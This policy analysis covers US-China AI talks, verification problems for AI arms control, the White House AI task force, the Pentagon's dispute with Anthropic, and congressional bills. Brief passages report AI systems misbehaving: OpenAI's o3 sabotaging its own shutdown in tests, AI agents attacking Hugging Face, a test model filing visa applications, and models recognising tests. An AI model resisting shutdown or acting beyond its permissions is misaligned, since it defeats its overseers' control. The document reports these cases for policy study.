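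The US and Chinese governments published closely matching terms. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange in November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to use it, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. The Chinese list puts the AI dialogue seventh and adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

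Neither government explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the talks to Axios, in an interview published on 3 October. He said his discussions with He Lifeng covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. He thought the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", and that they had begun to realize it after Kimi, Moonshot's model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. According to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), Bessent still "plans to propose" a notification process, a week after both governments announced the channel. The two governments may have agreed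 to have a channel but not on what information they would share through it.

Only Bessent has described this change of mind in Beijing, and he had an interest in presenting Chinese open-weight models as the problem. China's cybersecurity standards committee has acknowledged that open models' guardrails are weak, which lends his account some support, but China has not announced any limit on publishing weights.

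On 10 November, before leaving for China again, Bessent described his aims to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still described the incident channel as something they had agreed to establish. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he did not commit to slowing AI development, and quotes his warning that "our interests will not always coincide".

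Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China just beforehand. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked the two countries to deal with its security risks together and keep it under human control.

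The next day Bessent announced a more specific result. After returning from China, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switches the system on.

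In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that this promise was easy to make because no leader would hand that decision to a machine anyway. The promise Bessent described covers far more and would be harder to keep, because armies have strong reasons to automate tasks that require speed, such as shooting down drones.

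| Measure | How far it had got by early December 2026 | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol against misuse by non-state groups | Bessent announced it in May | The two sides had signed nothing by September |
| AI dialogue between governments | Agreed in May, set up in September | Any aim beyond exchanging views |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
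| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it in November | Which methods, and for which models |
| Memorandum on military crises | The armed forces agreed in September to conclude one | Whether it will cover AI |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | What "involved" means |
| Chip controls | Kept out of the September talks | Everything |

Of all these, only the talks were clearly under way. Throughout the year, American officials tended to name specific threats, while Chinese accounts kept to general aims such as human control. That may reflect diplomatic style more than disagreement, since Chinese domestic documents describe uncontrolled systems in detail. Either way, Washington could not point to a Chinese promise of any specific action if a dispute arose.

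### Will anybody answer?

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. The link was useful even without trust, because each government wanted the other to understand what it was doing.

China and the United States already have hotlines, but China has not always answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials sometimes see crisis hotlines as a way for the United States to act more boldly at lower risk, and declining a call is also a way to show displeasure. An AI agent spreading between networks could do a lot of damage while a ministry decided whether to answer.

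An AI channel would probably work better between technical staff than between ministers. Engineers could tell each other which addresses an agent was using, how it got in and whether its developer had stopped it, without settling who was to blame. Computer emergency teams in many countries already exchange such details about ordinary hacking. The two governments would also have to agree on what to report. Rules that covered every unexpected action by an agent would produce too many reports to read, while rules that covered only deaths or major damage would leave out the Medicare breach.

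Some parts of a test are riskier to share than others. A government can describe how to run a fair test, such as how many attempts to allow a model, without revealing much. The questions in a test of biological weapons skill are more sensitive, because a list of what amateurs find hardest would help them. Results are the most sensitive, since a rival could learn from them what a model can do and where its guardrails fail. So the two sides might usefully share methods while keeping most questions and results to themselves.

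### What inspectors could count

Agreements that limit AI would need much better evidence of compliance than a phone call. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from what happened next. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit suspicious sites, but they might also be spies. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than scientific calculations.

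Three or seven inspections a year might have made repeated cheating risky, but neither number could have proved that nobody was cheating. Suppose that instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one tremor was a bomb test, the chance of finding it would be 6 per cent with three inspections and 14 per cent with seven. If four were bomb tests, the chance of catching at least one would be about 23 per cent with three inspections and 46 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious places first.

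The talks failed, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

Later agreements worked best for things that inspectors could see and count. A missile silo is large, stays where it is and has no peaceful use, so satellites can do much of the monitoring. Biology is at the other extreme because, as Daley explains, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, along with governments' disputes over exports and secret defensive research.

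Measurements have sometimes solved hard problems in arms control. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had identical first stages, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart partly by the radiation from their warheads, because an SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one. Nobody has a comparable instrument for showing what an AI model will do.

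What they could check for AI is mostly the equipment and the events around a model:

| What to check | How | What inspectors might miss | What they might learn besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales records, inventories and location checks | Smuggled chips and secret factories | How much computing power a country could mobilise |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and visits | What the chips are working on | Which sites do military work |
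| Large training runs | Usage logs, or chips that certify how they were used | Runs split among several companies or countries | How a developer trains its best models |
| Models before release | Agreed or joint tests | Models that nobody releases, and models that recognise a test | A model's abilities and weaknesses |

Large training runs are good to monitor because they need many chips, a lot of power and weeks or months of work, which leaves evidence before the model exists. But they become a less reliable guide to danger as training methods improve, and some models gain new abilities by "thinking" for longer when they answer, without another training run.

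### Why absence is hard to prove

An inspector who finds a hidden project has proved that it exists. One who finds nothing has only made it less likely. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a secret project, and that its search would find such a project 80 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

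That is about 5 per cent. A search that worked 95 per cent of the time would still leave a chance of about 1 per cent. A superpower with thousands of warheads can tolerate a small chance that its rival has hidden a few more. It may not accept the same chance if it believes one hidden AI project could give the rival permanent dominance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, counts this uneven burden of proof among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements, but argues that such checks may still be workable.

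Daley's test case is a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let a joint technical body monitor it. The agreement would provide warning of these runs but would not require either country to stop them. It would suit both governments if each expected the other to keep developing AI and thought a short lead would not become permanent. A government that expected its lead to be decisive would rather not declare its runs.

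Even under this limited agreement, fear of espionage and doubt about cheating could reinforce each other. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make espionage easier. Better technology does not necessarily help, because an AI system that can detect an illegal training run in a stream of data may also be able to infer a laboratory's schedule or how often its chips break down.

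Daley's main proposal is to give inspectors the answer they need and nothing else. A chip might certify that it took no part in a run above the limit, without revealing what it was doing instead. The inspected country would also need proof of what the inspectors had collected and kept. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. A LessWrong post, *If you can't trust then verify*, describes a draft by a researcher named Cankaya that applies similar principles to checking what goes on inside a rival's data centre. The post expresses more confidence than Daley does that such checks could support enforceable deals.

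Checks would also have to catch an illegal training run while it is under way, because once the developer has finished the model and copied it, the other side can no longer stop it. Both sides would need a quick way to demand an explanation, and they would have to agree on penalties, such as loss of access to the other country's market.

### "A disastrous mistake"

Some strategists think AI arms control is misguided. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, argue that treaties bind democracies more than dictatorships. They expect American courts and officials to make American companies comply, but say the Chinese Communist Party could stop anyone in China from enforcing a treaty there. They compare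 this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and with the Soviet Union's record during the Cold War.

They also think China wants an agreement because it is behind and would gain if it secretly sped up while everyone else slowed down. Inspections could not prevent this, in their view, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a hacking campaign, and an inspector counting equipment could not tell the difference. They also worry about repeating past schemes for sharing technology, because some of the materials and training that countries received through Atoms for Peace ended up in weapons programmes.

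Dodge and Hochberg instead want the United States and its allies to deny China what it lacks, including chips, chipmaking machines, cloud computing and skilled people. They cite estimates that these advantages will last five to ten years and want American developers to go as fast as possible in the meantime. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains much of their argument about verification.

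Their point about unequal obedience is serious. A Chinese court is unlikely to enforce a treaty against the Party's wishes, and Chinese employees who reported cheating would take far greater risks than American ones. The Soviet record is more mixed than they suggest. Moscow cheated on an enormous scale on the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors. It also built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 missile-defence treaty, but American satellites found it, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and tore it down. Under the intermediate-range missile treaty, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors watched, although Washington later accused Russia of building a forbidden one. This record suggests that compliance depends at least as much on what inspectors can see as on who signs, which is discouraging for AI software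 but less so for data centres.

China's behaviour in September does not fit well with the view that Beijing wants a treaty to slow America down. American AI executives were publicly asking for a slower pace, which would have suited that aim, but China's Foreign Ministry rejected the idea. Beijing may instead want rules that give it influence over others, as Dodge and Hochberg say of the cooperation organisation it founded.

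Their alternative, denying China computing power, also relies on tracking chips. They describe restricted chips passing through Singapore, and Chinese customers renting banned hardware or using American models through the cloud. Denial will also fail unless Washington can overcome such evasion, and if it can, it could use much of the same information to check an agreement. They could fairly answer that sellers can enforce a denial policy alone, whereas counting the chips China already has, or makes at home, would need China's help.

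A denial policy does the least to address uncontrolled AI, although Dodge and Hochberg take that danger seriously. They cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI models may act to protect themselves and that controlling the spread of the most capable ones is incredibly important. Keeping chips from China would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, and developing AI faster would leave less time to learn why they attacked.

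### Small steps and binding limits

The objections to AI arms control are much stronger against agreements to limit AI development than against agreements to share warnings. If two countries agree to cap their training runs and one cheats, the other falls behind because it kept its promise. If they agree to report dangerous incidents and one stays silent, the other is roughly where it would have been without the agreement. A false report could do some harm by passing off an attack as an accident, but the government that receives it can check it against its own records and need not believe it.

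| | Incident reports and shared testing methods | Advance notice of large training runs | Limits on training or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side gives up | Some embarrassment and a little secrecy | Surprise, and some industrial secrets | The chance to get ahead |
| Evidence needed | Little | Records from chips and data centres | Good evidence that no hidden project exists |
| Cost if the other side cheats | Small | A late or missing warning | Possibly a decisive disadvantage |
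| What it could prevent | Confusion and retaliation after an accident | Panic about a sudden breakthrough | The dangerous system itself |

Many people who fear loss of control find the small steps inadequate because of the bottom row. Washington can use a hotline to tell Beijing that an American system has escaped, but a hotline does nothing to stop a developer from building that system. If each government treats the dialogue as proof that it is dealing with the danger, the talks could even make stronger measures less likely.

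Governments often make promises they have no way to check. AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University publication, found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and describes these as the most fragile when trust declines. The promise about humans in military decisions would belong in that group.

Rivals have options between a hotline and a cap on AI. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think AI is too widely available for a complete ban on its military use, but that governments might be able to prohibit particular uses, as they have with some other weapons. The researchers whom Perry World House and RAND brought together in 2025 also judged traditional arms control a poor fit for very advanced AI. They discussed an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. A cartel run by the United States and China would suit the two countries that are ahead,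 but it would give India and Brazil another reason to complain about a divide between haves and have-nots.

Governments could also start without foreign inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes that the United States and Russia check nuclear limits with satellites and other remote sensors, because Russia now opposes intrusive visits. Governments could use the same approach to count large data centres and estimate their power use. They could not distinguish a training run from millions of people using a chatbot, so remote monitoring would support an agreement on how much computing power a country has, but not on how the country uses it.

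Technical work can begin before any of these choices are made. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a conference in California that April where more than 100 experts from governments, laboratories and AI companies began to discuss controls for emerging dangers. The best precedent may be the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and trying out ways to detect nuclear tests before governments agreed on a comprehensive ban in 1996. Daley warns that AI is developing too fast for another twenty-year project, and suggests short rounds of testing that laboratories and chipmakers could begin on their own. The 1996 treaty has never entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring stations operate anyway, and they detected all six of North Korea's nuclear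 tests.

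## Who gains power when AI becomes a security threat?

A government that promises to report AI incidents to a rival must first make its own companies report them to it, which gives someone at home power over those companies. Securitisation theory, which concerns how officials use grave threats to justify exceptional measures, suggests that this power will go to the president and the security agencies. That was about half right in the United States in 2026, where the executive branch gained wide discretion over particular AI companies but also invited them to write many of their own safety rules.

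### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also names Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members.

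The force builds on a voluntary accord that the White House announced on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that no court can enforce it.

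The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day deadline, so the force's answers are due around 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

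That week the force's leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or "a failure to take responsibility". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and successful attempts to get around guardrails.

The members met again on 12 November. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) says Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. They also discussed how to let banks, energy companies and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December, so companies could lose some legal protection just as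 the government asked for more reports.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has no part in the task force, Geller noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). CISA is the civilian agency that helps hospitals, water companies and other essential services defend their computers. Under the June executive order, its director was to help design the framework for testing frontier models (text reproduced by CNAS, 2026). None of the task force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which already runs the reviews of new models. Both agencies therefore have less say than the personnel office, although they have the most practical experience of the problem.

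### What an intelligence chief changes

Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies but has no general power to regulate private companies. Putting him in charge therefore gives the force mainly information and access to the president, rather than legal authority.

His position could still affect which dangers get attention. Intelligence agencies exist to watch foreign adversaries, so their reports will contain more about Chinese hackers than about a badly supervised AI agent in California. The visa case suggests that the members have not ignored badly supervised agents. An intelligence chief's staff are also used to keeping their work secret, whereas hospitals and foreign governments need prompt public warnings about AI incidents.

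Clayton's career was mostly in finance and law. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020 and brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, according to his official biography from ODNI, where he now works. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects this experience to shape the task force's work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen predicts that Clayton will let the six companies in the accord form a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

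The precedent is weaker than it looks because the stockbrokers' body is backed by law. Most brokers must join, the SEC approves its rules, and the SEC can overturn its penalties. Clayton had those powers over brokers as SEC chairman, but he has no similar powers over AI companies now. Nguyen wants to make up for some of this by admitting banks, hospitals, government laboratories and public-interest groups to the AI body and letting them take complaints to a government overseer. Without such changes, Nguyen writes, nobody will trust six companies that define safety and also judge whether they have achieved it.

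The officials also disagree about how much control they want. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Bessent and Wiles as quietly encouraging some oversight, while Michael and David Sacks worry that new rules would slow development or protect the largest companies from competition. Kupor said that innovation must not face a bottleneck, and Clayton has promised to prevent overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). So far, an intelligence chief has presided over a fairly permissive policy, which has given both the White House and AI companies more influence.

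### A supplier treated as an adversary

The Pentagon was much less permissive with Anthropic, which it declared a "supply chain risk" in March 2026. The term comes from procurement law and reflects governments' worry that a supplier may have hidden a back door in equipment or software, or may let a foreign intelligence service do so. After alarm about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act in 2018, which lets officials exclude a risky supplier without proof of sabotage.

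Anthropic, an American company, had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to reconstruct what happened next. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused. Hegseth made his formal finding on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

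Hegseth had relied on two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In August a California judge struck down one designation. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation", Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

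*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

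The rulings conflict less than they seem to in the headlines. The appeals court asked whether the department had adequate grounds for its conclusion, which is easier to show than that Claude was actually dangerous. The laws also differ in whom they cover. The older procurement law defines the risk as sabotage or manipulation by "an adversary", whereas the 2018 Act's definition covers "any person", and so more easily includes an American company that refuses a contract term.

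The Pentagon has a real problem, because commanders would not want to depend on a supplier's opinion about which lawful orders are acceptable. An army that buys a missile can use it without the manufacturer's agreement. But Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and officers cannot easily check what it will refuse to do, even though a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

But the department could have dealt with that danger by ending the contract and buying from a competitor. Under the label, contractors must also keep Claude out of defence work. And Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a negotiation, whereas a saboteur would usually hide its intentions. If the government punishes open objections with a label designed for hidden threats, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about their own objections.

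The US government was also inconsistent about the danger. Less than four months after the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply its more capable Mythos 5 to selected government agencies. Officials could defend both decisions, since a model may be useful for finding software flaws but unsuitable for running a battle. Still, the contrast suggests that the dispute was more about who controls the terms of use than about whether anyone had compromised the model.

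### Secret tests and single decisions

The supply-chain label was public, and Anthropic could sue over it. Developers have much less to challenge in the government's system for testing frontier models. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that they may decline to give the government early access but cannot opt out of the NSA's classified assessment of their models' hacking abilities.

The framework for what happens next was still secret in early November. By October the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi's sources. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, complains that Commerce has claimed broad authority over access to AI models, even though the June order gave it only a consultative role in designing the classified test. The center also says that cuts have removed decades of cybersecurity expertise from the agencies meant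 to do this work, and that the Treasury, which the order gives a leading role, lacks the knowledge to make up for the loss.

Critics fear that deciding case by case in secret will lead to favouritism. Such decisions can cause problems even if officials take no bribes and hold no grudges. A company that cannot see the standard cannot show that the government applied a different one to its competitor. A company whose next model is under review also has a reason to sign the president's accord, praise his policies and avoid suing him, which the public would see only as friendly relations between business and government.

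The evidence of actual favouritism is mixed. The California court found that the government punished one AI company for its views, but the reviews have covered three direct competitors, and the June export controls on Anthropic soon ended. However, the retaliation case became public only because Hegseth issued a formal label under laws that allow a company to go to court. If a reviewer quietly held a model back for an extra three weeks, the company would have no formal decision to challenge in court.

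Secret decisions can still get independent scrutiny. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears government requests for secret surveillance, and since 2015 its judges have been able to appoint outsiders with security clearances to argue against the government. Congress could create a similar role for classified decisions about AI models. Critics would still have to trust people whose work they could not read, but a company would have someone to hear its complaint.

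### The case for the security agencies

Civilian regulators cannot judge some dangers without secret knowledge. A tester needs to know how nuclear warheads work to tell whether a model's advice about them is accurate. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American arsenal, built a tool to detect dangerous nuclear questions. The company could hardly have built it alone. Intelligence officers may also know which foreign groups are already trying to misuse a model. Nguyen proposes a "national security bridge" that would bring such knowledge into industry standards through Sandia National Laboratories or a similar centre.

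Speed is probably the best argument for using security powers. If a newly released model gave amateurs workable instructions for making a virus, few people would want officials to spend months collecting public comments. The June export letter took Anthropic's models offline within hours.

The argument supports a limited power to act before review. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the order can take effect at once. The holder can then appeal to a separate board, which must decide within 60 days. A similar rule for AI could let an official suspend a model immediately but require a public explanation and an independent ruling soon afterwards. The official need not work for an intelligence agency, which would lack the legal power. In the United States, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon hold the powers that have stopped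 or excluded an AI product.

### Does security thinking weaken safety?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that treating AI as an arms race makes countries less secure. It starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the first atomic bombs and then worked on nuclear power. Starr asked how much risk a society should accept from a new technology. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit close to the risks of ordinary life, about one death a year for every 10,000 people. In a country of 340 million, that limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year, somewhat fewer than die on American roads. He proposed a far stricter target for designers.

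Starr also thought that engineers should estimate the risk and that a democracy's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that no government has set a limit on acceptable risk from AI. Companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap, and have used competition with China to justify accepting more danger in military and other critical systems. Terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" have also lost the strict meanings they had in older industries. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this could lead to unreliable software in the systems an enemy would most like to exploit.

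Some events in 2026 support them. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions, and the June memorandum put fast adoption first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accuses the memorandum of giving only "lip service" to constitutional rights. But in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group ARI, praises the memorandum's plans for testing AI systems and updating the guidance on autonomous weapons.

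The argument fits less well outside the armed forces. The same administration restricted two Anthropic models over a reported weakness and asked OpenAI to delay a wide release, which made its standard for public use stricter, at least for a while. Security officials seem to accept more risk from AI they want to use than from AI that others might get. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is therefore stronger about the race with China than about security framing in general, because someone who considers AI a grave threat can conclude that everyone should slow down.

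They also describe existential risks from AI as speculative and as a pretext for faster adoption. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents make it harder to dismiss the concern about control. But those incidents also support their case, because an agent that ignores its instructions during a test is poorly suited to controlling a weapon.

### What security practitioners believe

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included military officers, civilian officials and technical experts.

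| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Adversaries' misuse of AI | 72% ranked it among the three greatest threats to US national security |
| Human-level AI | 63% expected it by 2032, and 80% by 2035 |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 | One in four put the chance at 10% or more |
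| Whether that risk is acceptable | 61% of those who answered both questions put it at or above their own limit |
| Whether operators could restore control of an agent that exceeded its limits | 48% said it depended entirely on implementation; 26% thought it difficult or impossible |

These people worried most about human adversaries, as their jobs would suggest, but they did not dismiss loss of control. Only one in four put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, so many of the 61 per cent must have set their own limit below 10 per cent.

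The respondents' estimates look alarming by Starr's standard. A quarter of them put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 10 per cent or more, and 10 per cent over 24 years is about 0.4 per cent a year. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of the population, each person's risk of dying in it would be about 4 in 10,000 a year, four times Starr's upper limit for nuclear power. This result depends heavily on the assumed number of deaths.

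The sample was not random, and 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the figures do not show what a typical colonel thinks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey. But the attack on Hugging Face's systems cannot explain the concern about control, because responses closed on 15 July, the day before the company disclosed it.

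The respondents did not think security agencies were ready to take over. They saw the main weaknesses in defence as slow responses, unsuitable laws and poor coordination, rather than missing technology. They also agreed that the government does not have enough independent capacity to test AI systems. Giving an agency the power to block models would do little good if it had to rely on the developer to identify the dangerous ones.

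### Who could block a model under the bills in Congress?

Congress has mostly watched while the president and his officials made these decisions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would write the power to block dangerous models into law: Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would prohibit some systems outright.

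| Power | Who may block a model | On what standard | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter, as used in June 2026 | The commerce secretary | Officials' view of the risk, with no published test | A licence application; the law excludes most ordinary court review |
| Supply-chain designation | The defense secretary, for Pentagon systems and work | A risk of sabotage or manipulation | Federal courts |
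| FRONTIER Act | A new Commerce regulator | Danger, without binding federal safety standards | Ordinary court review, unless the final law excludes it |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce regulator | An advanced model needs approval before release | The same |
| SAFE AI Act | A new Commerce regulator | Danger, judged with help from evaluators inside companies | The same |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | Superintelligence, or any of a list of "precursor" traits | A court could decide whether a model has the listed traits |

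By default, appeals would fall under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. That would give developers much more protection than they had against the June letter. But a court case can easily outlast a model's commercial life, so a quick appeal would matter more to a company than a thorough one.

The MONITOR Act would change who benefits from delay. A developer can usually release a model while officials decide whether to block it, but if the developer needs approval first, a slow or understaffed regulator keeps the model off the market without ever refusing it. Requiring approval is safer when officials cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, but it also makes it easy for them to punish a company they dislike by delaying a decision. A fixed deadline would limit this abuse.

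Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might have no clearer idea than Anthropic did in June of what would get its model blocked. The draft SAFE AI Act would give officials better evidence, because evaluators inside a company could see systems that it never releases. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than the time between GPT-5's release and December 2026.

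The Sanders and Casar bill leaves the least to officials' discretion because Congress would choose the forbidden traits, but choosing them well is difficult. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the list would catch systems people already use. A broad list would also let prosecutors choose which of many offending companies to pursue, restoring the discretion the bill seems to remove.

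The three regulatory proposals would put a civilian department in charge, which partly addresses the worry about intelligence agencies and secrecy. But the same department sent the June letter, and the president could still fire its head at will. Congress could instead give the job to a commission whose members the president cannot easily dismiss, but in recent years the Supreme Court has increasingly allowed presidents to remove the heads of such bodies. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.
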